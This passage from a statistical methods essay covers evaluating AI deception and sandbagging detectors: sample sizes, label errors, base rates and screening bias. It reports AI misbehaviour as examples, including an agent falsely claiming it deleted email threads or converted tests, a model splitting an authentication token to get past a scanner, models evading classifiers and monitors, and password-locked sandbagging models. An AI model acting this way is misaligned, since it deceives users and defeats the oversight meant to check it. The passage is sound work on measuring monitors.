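| A step | 4,807 | 0.012 |
| An attack episode | 349 | 0.045 |
| An attack episode, with ρ = 0.1 within scenarios | 103 | 0.083 |
| A scenario | 14 | 0.23 |

Steps are the wrong unit for counting positives because later steps in an episode follow from earlier ones, and the probe scores them with the earlier ones in context. The episode row assumes that all of an episode's steps have the same placement value. If they vary, an episode counts as somewhat more than one positive. For the third row, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a design effect of 3.4 for clusters of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, which leaves about 29% of the nominal sample size.

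Whether to resample episodes or scenarios depends on the claim. Hollinsworth and colleagues resampled episodes, so their intervals describe new runs of the same 14 scenarios. A claim about new scenarios requires resampling scenarios. Each scenario supplies both honest and attack episodes, so one that raises all scores has little effect on the AUROC, but one whose side task is unusually easy to spot raises only the attack scores. The 14 scenarios are also not a random sample, because Hollinsworth and colleagues chose them from 26 and left out those whose steps were hard to label one at a time.

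*Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026), a breast imaging study, resamples patients because the patient is "the level at which the model must generalize". The same principle applies to prompts. If evaluators claim only that a monitor is at chance on their 30 prompts, differences between prompts no longer add error, and 300 positives with ρ = 0.3 count as about 429, but the result doesn't cover other prompts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes this point about language models as raters, where consistency across repeated runs supports conclusions only about the rating prompt and model used.

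When clusters are nested, the highest level that the claim covers usually determines the width of the interval. Bay and colleagues analysed 3,143 blood-pressure visits by 966 people from 319 families. The AUROC was 0.76 in all three of their analyses, but the 95% interval was 0.74–0.77 when they ignored clustering, 0.73–0.78 when they allowed for repeated visits, and 0.72–0.79 when they also allowed for families.

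Evaluators should publish counts at every level so that readers can check the unit of analysis. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a developer's test with five responses to each of 328 prompts, in which four prompts counted as failures. The 95% interval for the failure rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response because the developer did not publish the number of failed responses.

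### Claims about whole models

If the claim is that an auditor cannot tell sandbagging models from honest ones, each model counts as one observation. Collecting thousands of answers from one model gives a more accurate estimate of its score, but does not show how another model would score. In *Telling FIBS*, probes tested on eight models with trained-in hidden goals had AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.997, depending on the model.

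Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran two games at the UK AI Security Institute. In each game, one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged by underperforming unless given a password. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models and state its confidence for each model.

With those confidence ratings as scores, the two games together have four positives and six negatives. The standard error at chance is √(11/288), or about 0.20, so a 90% interval would extend about 0.32 on each side of the estimate. The second game alone, with two positives and three negatives, has a standard error of 0.29. Taylor and colleagues state that they cannot estimate detection rates or give statistical guarantees from ten models and a single auditing team.

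Supporting a chance-level claim with δ = 0.10 would take about 143 sandbagging and 143 honest models, even if all the models were independent. Models built by the same team from the same base model are likely to resemble one another, so more could be needed.

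## How wrong labels push AUROC towards 0.5

The planning formula assumes that every labelled positive has the target behaviour. But a human reviewer or a second model (a judge) usually reads each answer and labels it honest or deceptive, and some of these labels are wrong. The errors put honest answers among the positives and deceptive ones among the negatives, which makes the two classes more alike. This moves the AUROC towards 0.5, so a working detector can appear to perform no better than chance.

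### The attenuation identity

Suppose a fraction *a* of the labelled positives are really negatives, a fraction *b* of the labelled negatives are really positives, and the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores within each true class. Honest answers labelled deceptive then score like other honest answers, and likewise for deceptive answers labelled honest. Let *A* be the true AUROC. A random labelled positive and a random labelled negative form one of four kinds of pair, depending on whether each label is correct.

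| Labelled positive is really | Labelled negative is really | Share of pairs | Probability that the labelled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Positive | Positive | (1 − a)b | ½ |
| Negative | Negative | a(1 − b) | ½ |
| Negative | Positive | ab | 1 − A |

The observed AUROC is the average of the last column, weighted by the shares. Subtracting 0.5 removes the two middle rows and leaves (1 − a)(1 − b) − ab = 1 − a − b times the true distance from chance:

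Observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) · (true AUROC − 0.5)

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proved this identity in a study of training on wrong labels, and *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) extended it to a family of loss functions. Menon and colleagues describe AUROC as immune to label corruption because, when a + b is below 1, the detector with the highest AUROC on wrong labels also has the highest on correct ones. This is reassuring when choosing between detectors, but it doesn't help with a chance-level claim, which depends on the actual distance from 0.5.

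If 30% of the labelled positives are wrong and the negatives are all correct, a monitor with a true AUROC of 0.57 appears to have an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.549. That is within 0.05 of 0.5, although the true value is not. To keep a true margin of 0.05, the evaluators have to test with a margin of 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, which raises the number of labelled positives needed from 286 to about 583.

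The table extends this example to other error shares. The last column gives the probability that a monitor with a true AUROC of 0.55 passes if the evaluators have 286 labelled positives and leave the margin at 0.05.

| Labelled positives that are wrong | Corrected margin | Positives for 80% power | False passes without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 | 286 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.045 | 353 | 9% |
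| 20% | 0.040 | 447 | 14% |
| 30% | 0.035 | 583 | 22% |
| 50% | 0.025 | 1,142 | 43% |

Collecting more positives with the same rate of labelling errors makes false passes more likely. With 30% of labels wrong, this monitor appears to have an AUROC of 0.535. It passes half the time with 1,000 labelled positives and 98% of the time with 5,000, because the larger sample narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. A detector that really is at chance has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the labels, so wrong labels do not make it less likely to pass.

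Label errors also reduce the effective number of positives, multiplying it by (1 − a − b)². If 30% of the positive labels are wrong, 300 labelled positives are equivalent to 147 correctly labelled ones.

A medical simulation gives a check on the identity. In *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019) simulated a test with an AUROC of 0.977 on 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, then changed 5% of the diagnoses at random. The AUROC fell to 0.940 (95% interval 0.910 to 0.971), compared with the 0.929 predicted by the identity.

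### Why judges fail when the behaviour is rare

A judge can have high accuracy even when most of the answers it flags are honest. Suppose 0.1% of answers are deceptive, and a judge flags 90% of the deceptive answers (its sensitivity) and 1% of the honest ones (its false-positive rate). Of 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged answers, about 8%, are deceptive, so a is about 0.92. Of the 98,911 unflagged answers, 10 are deceptive, so b is about 0.0001.

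If evaluators use the judge's decisions as labels, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 appears to have an AUROC of about 0.53. The next table shows the same judge and detector at different base rates.

| Base rate | Flagged answers that are really deceptive | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.86 |
| 1% | 48% | 0.69 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 0.53 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the judge's false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000 for 90% of its flags to be correct.

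Evaluators therefore cannot rely on a judge's measured performance on a set with many positives. The judge in Asad and colleagues' study of confidence and deception had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.916 against human annotators. A judge with precision and recall of 91.6% on equal numbers of deceptive and honest answers has a false-positive rate of 8.4%. At a base rate of 1%, only about 10% of the answers it flags would be deceptive.

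### When the judge and the detector use the same cues

The identity fails if the labelling errors are related to the detector's scores. Suppose the judge tends to flag honest answers that hedge, and the detector also gives high scores to hedging. The wrongly flagged answers then score higher than other honest answers, and the AUROC rises because the judge and the detector make the same mistakes.

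When b is near zero, the observed AUROC is (1 − a) · A + a · H, where H is the probability that a wrongly flagged honest answer outscores a labelled negative. If 30% of labelled positives are wrong (a = 0.30) and H is 0.80, a detector that cannot detect deception (A = 0.5) has an observed AUROC of 0.59. If the labels come from the judge in the previous example, where 92% of flagged answers are wrongly flagged (a = 0.92), the same detector has an observed AUROC of 0.78 at the same H.

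The errors can also hide a real signal. If the judge wrongly flags short answers and the detector gives short answers low scores, H might be 0.27. With 30% of labelled positives wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.60 would have a measured AUROC of 0.50, whereas the identity gives 0.57.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that an imperfect reference diagnosis can make a test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the test and the reference are wrong about the same patients. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference in sensitivity and specificity between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. The same bias may arise when an evaluator uses a language model to label answers and then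 compares a language-model monitor with a probe. The monitor reads the same text as the labelling model and can be misled by the same wording, which would make the probe look worse by comparison.

A judge that uses evidence hidden from the detector is less likely to share the detector's mistakes. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares what an AI agent tells the user with a record of what it did. In one email task, the record shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota without deleting anything, but it reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. A judge model still has to compare the report with the record, and *AgentDecept* uses three votes from one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Repeated votes reduce random errors but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

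### Whether anyone can label strategic deception

A careful enough reviewer could find the correct label for every answer discussed so far. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that this is true of strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, they give three reasons for thinking that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence.

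**Conditioned responses.** An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may simply be reacting to the name. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model got past the monitor by describing the other applicants more critically. That could be a plan to conceal information or a habit that training rewarded. To tell which, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes.

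Many test prompts ask the model to role-play. In one from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. The model may not be trying to deceive anyone, just as an actor who speaks a false line is not trying to deceive the audience.

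Deception labels may be wrong when a prompt changes what the model believes. Researchers often establish a model's belief in one context and call the model deceptive if it contradicts that belief in another. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, getting it to say otherwise was very hard. Asking it to stop role-playing was enough when the prompt had told it to *pretend* to be Qwen.

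Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find all of them useful but incomplete.

| Workaround | Advantage | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | Such statements are easier to produce | The label still depends on the model's beliefs, and role-play is still ambiguous |
| Use the model's written reasoning | A stated plan to deceive is usually clear | Deception without a stated plan gets the label "honest" |
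| Train a model to lie or to hold a chosen belief | Researchers know what they trained for | Training may produce a reflex or fail to implant the belief, and a model that hides its belief is hard to check |
| Study deception in realistic tasks | A model's actions can contradict its claims | There are more possible explanations, and models may not deceive strategically there |
| Use simple deception and hope the detector generalises | This often works in machine learning | Nobody can confirm it without labelled examples of strategic deception |

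Hollinsworth and colleagues have since developed the first workaround. They count a statement as a knowing falsehood if the model believes the opposite, and they accept three kinds of evidence for belief. The transcript may contain clear evidence, such as a tool result. The model may give the opposite answer once the researchers remove whatever was pushing it to lie. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact. They used the first kind for their training set, so each label follows from the transcript alone, and they estimated that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Since the two classes are equal in size, that would shrink the AUROC's distance from 0.5 by about 1.5%. But they estimated the error rate by comparing the labels with another model's judgements, so it excludes any mistakes the two share.

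This approach addresses much of the objection about labels by changing what the labels mean. It leaves out true but misleading statements, and it doesn't show intent. The objection about changed beliefs also applies to the second kind of evidence, because removing the pressure changes the prompt.

The attenuation identity cannot correct a chance-level claim for this uncertainty, because nobody can estimate a without some way to recognise strategic deception. Evaluators can still calculate how much the result depends on a. For example, if half of their positives were role-play and scored like honest answers, an AUROC within 0.05 of chance would be compatible with a true AUROC of up to 0.60 for strategic deception. It is safer to claim only what the labels establish, such as that a monitor is at chance on answers that contradict a fact in the system prompt.

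Even that narrower kind of label can miss lies, because MASK checks each response against one chosen statement. In a prompt about a church with a rodent problem, a model admitted that staff knew about the rodents but invented reassuring details, including a pest control company, and MASK labels this response honest. Smith and colleagues found that a judge reading the full transcripts often disagreed with MASK's labels, and the researchers frequently sided with the judge. They add that such errors matter less for MASK's original purpose of comparing how often different models lie.

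### Deception, sandbagging and hidden messages

Evaluators can label some behaviours with more certainty than others. For deception, they can often prove that a statement is false, but it is harder to prove that the model believed it was false, and hardest to prove intent. Games can make the facts clear. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows which room is deadly. Its label depends on how clearly its messages warned the others, and whether they steered anyone into that room or endorsed a plan that did.

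To label a wrong answer as sandbagging, evaluators need evidence that the model could have done better, such as correct answers to the same questions under other conditions. Otherwise, it may have made an honest mistake. With password-locked models, such as those in Taylor and colleagues' auditing games, researchers know when the model is holding back. But if such a model answers 80% of questions correctly with the password and none without it, about a fifth of its wrong answers without the password would have been wrong even with it. Smith and colleagues think password-locked models probably show a conditioned response, so they may not represent a model that decides to underperform.

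Positive labels are most certain when the target behaviour is hiding messages. If evaluators gave the model a message and a code, they can decode each output and keep only those that decode to the message. Negatives from ordinary use are less certain, because an output that doesn't decode with known codes may still use an unknown one. This matters little if hidden messages are rare, because b is then close to zero.

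### Reviewing labels and correcting the margin

Evaluators can estimate a and b by having people review random samples of the labelled positives and labelled negatives. If reviewers instead look mainly at answers the detector flagged, they will overstate its sensitivity and understate its specificity, a problem that *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls partial verification bias.

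If the labelled answers come from several sources, reviewers should sample each in proportion to its size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, with the answers grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 reviewed answers, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points under proportional sampling and by 4.6 when equal numbers came from each group.

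Another approach is to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on a separate human-labelled set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to use those rates to estimate the true share of positives, with a confidence interval that allows for error in both datasets. Menon and colleagues give formulas that turn the judge's error rates and the base rate into a and b. However, relying on measured error rates works poorly when positives are rare. In the earlier example, if the false-positive rate were 1.05% instead of 1% and the number of flags stayed the same, under 4% of the flags would be right, not 8%. Measuring the false-positive rate with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points would take about 40,000 reviewed honest answers. Reviewing 200 flagged answers would directly estimate the share that are right, with a standard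 error of about 2 percentage points.

The estimate of a is uncertain, so the corrected margin should use an upper confidence limit for a. If reviewers find that 60 of 200 labelled positives are wrong, the estimate is 30% and its one-sided 95% upper limit is about 35%. The corrected margin is then 0.65 × 0.05 ≈ 0.032, and the test needs about 680 labelled positives. If they had reviewed only 50 and found 15 wrong, the upper limit would be 41% and the test would need about 810. The limit and the test each have a 5% risk of error, so the total risk of a false pass could reach 10%. Evaluators who want to keep the total risk to at most 5% can allow 2.5% for each.

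Reviewing every labelled positive and removing the wrong ones often takes less work than correcting the margin. If 30% are wrong, reviewing 409 leaves about 286 correct positives, enough for 80% power at δ = 0.05. For the rare behaviour, where 8% of the judge's flags are correct, reviewers would have to read about 3,460 flagged answers. Correcting the margin would take about 42,000 flagged answers, drawn from almost 4 million ordinary ones. The confirmed positives would still exclude the 10% of deceptive answers that the judge missed, which may be the subtler ones.

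Choi and colleagues also found that a judge seldom reduces the number of human labels needed to estimate accuracy. They had eight models judge one another's answers and calculated that only 6 of the 56 pairs would save any labels on one benchmark, and none would on the other. More automated judgements could not make up for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. For *DECOR* (2026), two experts independently labelled 600 scenarios from DeceptionBench, which previously had only a model's labels. On the 120 economic scenarios, they agreed on 96.7% of responses and 93.3% of the reasoning behind them. In some academic scenarios, deliberate vagueness was hard to tell from a teacher's simplification. High agreement is good evidence against random errors, but McHugh and colleagues warn that reviewers who share a misconception will agree on wrong labels.

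### Leaving out unclear cases

Evaluators can also drop the answers that reviewers disagree about. This removes many wrong labels, but the result then applies only to answers that reviewers agree on. McHugh and colleagues analysed a blood test for sepsis, using diagnoses from three experts and from the doctors at each hospital.

| Patients included | Number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All, with a forced diagnosis for unclear cases | 447 | 0.818 |
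| Those with a majority diagnosis | 410 | 0.852 |
| Those on whom all experts and the hospital agreed | 290 | 0.887 |

The increase could mean that the remaining diagnoses were more accurate, or that the remaining patients were easier to diagnose. When McHugh and colleagues added random errors to the 290 agreed diagnoses, at the rates they had estimated for the larger groups, the AUROC fell to 0.839 and 0.815. Wrong diagnoses could therefore explain most of the difference, but the excluded patients may also have been harder to diagnose.

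Research on human lies suggests that clear-cut examples can be easier to classify. In the meta-analysis *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher in studies where the truth was clear but unverifiable, typically because researchers told participants whether to lie, than in studies that could verify it. This is possibly because such instructions separate lies from truth more cleanly.

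If unclear cases are harder for the detector, leaving them out raises the AUROC and makes a chance-level claim harder to support. If the equivalence test still passes, the claim covers only the clear cases. Putting all the unclear cases in one class is riskier. The judge used by Asad and colleagues labels an answer non-deceptive when there is too little evidence, which may put deceptive answers among the negatives and increase b. Zhang and colleagues keep uncertain cases separate and report how many runs received a definite label. Evaluators can do the same, then run the test with the unclear cases left out, with them counted as positives, and with them counted as negatives. If all three tests pass, the claim doesn't depend on how the evaluators handled those cases.

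## Collecting positives that occur in ordinary use

The most direct way to get positives is to look for them in a model's work for real users. Evaluators usually want their claim to cover these cases, and prepared tests can miss them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that got around restrictions in ways the company's existing tests had missed. In one case, a scanner stopped the model after detecting an authentication token. The model then split the token into two pieces and reassembled them at run time, so the scanner never received the whole token.

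Behaviour like this is rare, so evaluators may have to search a very large number of outputs to find enough of it.

### How many outputs the search takes

At a base rate of p, finding m positives takes m/p outputs on average. The table uses the numbers of positives needed for 80% power when there are plenty of negatives.

| Base rate | δ = 0.10 (72 positives) | δ = 0.05 (286 positives) | δ = 0.02 (1,785 positives) |
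|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,200 | 28,600 | 178,500 |
| 0.1% | 72,000 | 286,000 | 1.8 million |
| 0.01% | 720,000 | 2.9 million | 18 million |
| 0.001% | 7.2 million | 28.6 million | 179 million |

A person or an automatic judge has to label all of these outputs, but the detector only needs to score the positives and a random sample of about ten negatives per positive. At a base rate of 0.001% and one cent per output, labelling with an automatic judge would cost $286,000 for δ = 0.05. At that base rate, nearly everything the judge flagged would be a false alarm unless its false-positive rate were extremely low.

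Published rates differ by several orders of magnitude. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a model to judge 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from her own organisation, Transluce. She looked for two behaviours: weakening monitoring or review without permission, and overselling success. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it failed to convert. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences.

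Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the public sessions and 0.0% of Transluce's own sessions. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% and 0.1%, respectively. Collecting 286 severe cases of overselling would therefore take about 16,000 public sessions or 286,000 of Transluce's.

AI companies report lower rates from internal use. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 had found attempts to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, so collecting 286 of them would require more than 2.86 million completions. The monitoring found no sandbagging. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model covered its tracks after breaking a rule in under 0.001% of interactions in internal testing.

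OpenAI said in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of its internal coding-agent trajectories (full records of an agent's work) over five months. The monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and found no real case at the highest severity. If there were 30 million trajectories, the moderate alerts amount to about 0.003% of them, and collecting 286 real cases would take at least 8.6 million trajectories. When N trials produce no cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/N, which is one in 10 million for the highest severity. Collecting 286 of those cases would take at least 2.9 billion trajectories, assuming the monitor missed none.

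These rates are useful for planning but not for ranking companies or models. They cover different behaviours, and a session can contain many completions. They also include only the cases that a monitor found.

Evaluators can search for positives where the behaviour is common, but they should take the negatives from the same place. If the deceptive sessions come from SWE-chat and the honest ones from a company's internal traffic, a detector could separate them by programming style. When both come from the same population, the result applies to that population but may not apply to others.

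### Stopping at a planned number of positives

Suppose evaluators expect a base rate of 1% and collect 28,600 outputs. If the rate is 1%, they will usually get between 253 and 319 positives, and the power at δ = 0.05 will be between 73% and 85%. If the rate is 0.5%, they will get about 143 positives and the power will be 33%. If it is 0.3%, they will get about 86 positives and the test cannot pass.

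It is better to fix the number of positives at 286 and collect outputs until that number is reached, whatever the base rate turns out to be. At a rate of 1%, this takes 28,600 outputs on average, and a limit of 31,400 gives a 95% chance of finishing.

Stopping this way doesn't bias the AUROC, because the decision to stop depends only on the labels. The 286 positives are still a random sample of positives as long as the people labelling them don't see the detector's scores. The rule slightly biases the usual estimate of the base rate, m/N for m positives in N outputs, because the last output is always a positive. An unbiased estimate is (m − 1)/(N − 1).

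Evaluators should also set a maximum number of outputs in case the behaviour is much rarer than they expected. If they reach that maximum before finding enough positives, they can analyse the ones they have, but they cannot widen the margin to make up for the smaller sample. The model may also change during a long search. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model after the incidents, then changed both the model and its safeguards. Positives from before and after such a change may not belong in the same test.

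Some evaluators receive a fixed set of logs and cannot choose when to stop, so the number of positives is random. Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*, point out that DeLong's interval treats both class sizes as fixed. They derived an interval that treats only the total as fixed and compared it with DeLong's in simulations where the two classes were about equally likely.

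| Outputs in the test set | Coverage of DeLong's 95% interval | Coverage of the new 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91.5% | 72.7% |
| 200 | 94.6% | 93.7% |
| 2,000 | 94.9% | 94.8% |

With 2,000 outputs, the two intervals also had nearly the same average width, but with 20 the new interval was too narrow. Evaluators can therefore keep using DeLong's interval with the number of positives they got. That number contains no information about how the positives score, so if a set of logs happens to contain 250 positives instead of 286, the variance at chance is 1/(12 × 250) plus the small contribution from the negatives. Kampf and colleagues simulated only balanced classes, but this argument does not depend on balance.

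### Testing more than once

Evaluators can safely count positives as they arrive, but running the equivalence test repeatedly raises the chance of a false pass. Suppose a monitor has a true AUROC of 0.55 and δ is 0.05, so it should pass a single test only 5% of the time. The evaluators test it on 286 positives and it fails, so they collect another 286 and test it again on all 572. If they continue this way until it passes, the chance of a false pass is about 8% within two tests and 13% within five, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

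Evaluators who want to be able to test twice can split the 5% error rate between the two tests. Each test then uses a 95% confidence interval instead of a 90% one. They need about 350 positives for 80% power at the second test. If they run the first test at 175 positives, a detector at chance will pass it 26% of the time, so they will use about 305 positives on average, more than the 286 that a single test needs.

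Testing early often reduces the number of patients a drug trial needs, but it helps less when the claim is that the AUROC is at chance level, because the test cannot pass until the confidence interval is narrow. Most evaluators should compute the AUROC once, when they have collected the planned number of positives. Those who have already tested several times without a plan should report every test along with the final interval.

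### Screening outputs before review

Evaluators can reduce the amount of reviewing with two-stage sampling. They first apply a screen, which is a score that is quick to compute and related to the behaviour, such as a keyword search or a small model's rating. They then use the screen to divide the outputs into groups (strata) and review a random sample from each, taking a larger share of the strata where the behaviour seems more likely.

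The reviewed positives are no longer typical of all positives, so each output needs a weight. If the evaluators reviewed one in 50 outputs from a stratum, each of those outputs has a weight of 50, since it stands for itself and 49 others. In general, the weight w is 1 divided by the probability of review. Each positive–negative pair counts in proportion to the product of its two weights:

AUROC = (total weight of pairs in which the positive scores higher + half the total weight of tied pairs) / total weight of all pairs

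Tan and Heagerty (2019), in *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes from electronic medical records*, give this estimator for continuous scores. They studied radiology reports, which clinicians had to read to find out whether a patient had a spinal fracture, and used diagnostic codes in the patient's record as the screen.

In one of their examples, 10% of patients have the condition, and the screen flags 40% of those patients and 5% of the others. About 47% of flagged patients have the condition, compared with 6.6% of unflagged patients. Reviewing 250 patients from each group yields 134 cases on average. Finding as many by random sampling would take about 1,340 reviews.

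### What unequal weights cost

Unequal weights reduce the precision that each positive adds. With plenty of negatives, the AUROC estimate is the weighted mean of the positives' placement values. If those values are independent and each has variance σ², then:

Var(Â) = σ² · Σw² / (Σw)²

Effective number of positives = (Σw)² / Σw²

Survey researchers usually credit the second formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. Suppose evaluators reviewed every flagged output and found 100 positives, each with a weight of 1. They also reviewed one in 50 of the other outputs and found 20 more, each with a weight of 50. The weights add up to 1,100 and their squares to 50,100, so the effective number of positives is 1,100²/50,100, or about 24. The 20 heavily weighted positives have 91% of the total weight, so the other 100 hardly affect the estimate. The narrowest margin that gives 80% power is 0.17 with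 24 effective positives, compared with 0.08 if all 120 had equal weights.

By the same formula, the 134 cases in Tan and Heagerty's example are equivalent to only about 43 randomly sampled cases, fewer than the 50 that 500 random reviews would produce. Their simulations, which used the same kind of screen to estimate a model's AUROC for a condition with 5% prevalence, are consistent with this. Reviewing equal numbers of flagged and unflagged patients gave estimates about as variable as those from random sampling. Reviewing three flagged patients for every unflagged one gave noticeably more variable estimates, which they attributed to extreme weights. For 500 reviews, the formula gives an effective number of cases of 21 for the equal split and 11 for the three-to-one split, compared with 25 for random sampling.

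Screening helped more with training models, which was the paper's main purpose. In one simulation, a model trained on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged patients reached an AUROC of 0.85 with half as many reviews as random sampling needed. Evaluators testing a fixed detector are unlikely to see the same reduction.

The effective number is largest when the review rate in each stratum is proportional to the square root of the share of positives there. In the first example, this means reviewing about 100 flagged and 400 unflagged patients, which yields 73 cases with an effective number of 58.

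Screening saves more work when the behaviour is rarer and the screen catches most of it. The next table assumes a million outputs, a base rate of 0.1% and a screen that flags 1% of negatives. The evaluators review every flagged output and enough unflagged ones to reach an effective number of 286.

| Positives that the screen flags | Positives found among flagged outputs | Positives found among the rest | Total reviews |
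|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | – | – | 286,000 |
| 40% | 400 | 116 | 202,000 |
| 60% | 600 | 55 | 147,000 |
| 80% | 800 | 15 | 84,000 |
| 90% | 900 | 4 | 49,000 |

Tan and Heagerty advise choosing a screen mainly for its specificity (the share of negatives left unflagged), because high specificity increases the number of cases most. For estimating AUROC, sensitivity can matter more, since the positives the screen misses have the large weights. In the 60% row, cutting the share of negatives flagged from 1% to 0.1% reduces the number of reviews only from 147,000 to 139,000, while raising the share of positives flagged from 60% to 80% reduces it to 84,000.

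The figures in the last row are uncertain because the evaluators would expect only four positives from the unflagged outputs, each with a weight of about 26, and might easily find one or eight. The formula also assumes that positives in every stratum have the same score distribution. For the test itself, evaluators should replace σ² · Σw² with Σw²(V − Â)², where V is each positive's weighted placement value, and add the corresponding term for the negatives.

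### When the detector finds its own positives

The detector under test is the worst choice of screen. If reviewers read only the outputs it scored highly, every positive they find will have a high score. Weighting cannot correct this, because the low-scoring positives had no chance of being reviewed.

The AUROC estimate is instead too low when a monitor blocks the outputs it flags and the evaluators take their positives from what got through. Those positives all have low scores, so a working monitor can seem no better than chance. The table shows both problems for a monitor whose threshold flags 10% of negatives, assuming that scores for positives and negatives are normally distributed with equal spread.

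| Outputs in the test set | Measured AUROC if the true value is 0.50 | Measured AUROC if the true value is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| All positives and all negatives | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Flagged positives and all negatives | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Missed positives and all negatives | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Flagged positives and flagged negatives | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Missed positives and missed negatives | 0.50 | 0.58 |

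"Missed negatives" here are the negatives the monitor did not flag. In the third row, a monitor that would be useful to the company in the earlier example has a measured AUROC of 0.52 and could pass an equivalence test with δ = 0.05. Taking both classes from the flagged outputs avoids the absurd value of 0.95, but the AUROC then measures only how well the monitor ranks outputs it has already flagged.

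A different screen causes a milder form of the same bias if it responds to the same cues as the detector. Suppose reviewers find only the 10% of positives that score highest on the screen and compare them with ordinary negatives. If the screen's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the detector's, a detector that performs at chance would appear to have an AUROC of about 0.74.

A company's incident records are a poor test set for a probe if cases enter them only after another probe flags them. This can easily happen. For example, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of monitoring, starting with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, investigative agents and a human response.

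### How to reduce the selection bias

One remedy is to screen with different evidence, which could be a record of an agent's actions if the monitor reads its messages. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used the reactions of ChatGPT users. Reasoning models searched past conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. In conversations where the user's mood had worsened, ChatGPT was about twice as likely to have violated OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

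That is useful for finding new kinds of failure, which was the aim, but it would save an evaluator almost no reviewing. If the screen flagged 10% of conversations, the other 90% would still contain about 82% of the violations. The screen could also miss successful lies, since a user who believes a lie has no reason to be upset by it.

Whatever screen they use, evaluators need a random sample of the outputs it scored low. Every output must have a known, nonzero chance of review. With two screens, evaluators can sample from four strata (outputs flagged by both, by either one alone, or by neither). The stratum that neither screen flagged is the most important to include, even though reviewers will find few positives there.

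A small sample of the unflagged outputs can be falsely reassuring. Suppose reviewers find 600 positives among the flagged outputs and none in a random sample of 10,000 from the 989,000 unflagged ones. The upper limit on the rate is 3 in 10,000, so the unflagged outputs could still contain about 297 positives, a third of the total. If the detector's AUROC is 0.50 for the flagged positives, its AUROC for all positives could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.67, depending on how it ranks the unflagged positives. To narrow that range to between 0.475 and 0.525, reviewers would have to check about 94,000 unflagged outputs and find no positives, and the range would still not account for sampling error among the 600 flagged positives.

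Evaluators who cannot do this can make a narrower claim. If all their positives came from a keyword search, they can test whether the monitor performs at chance on deceptive answers that contain those keywords, using honest answers with the same keywords as negatives.

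## Producing positives by instruction, training or construction

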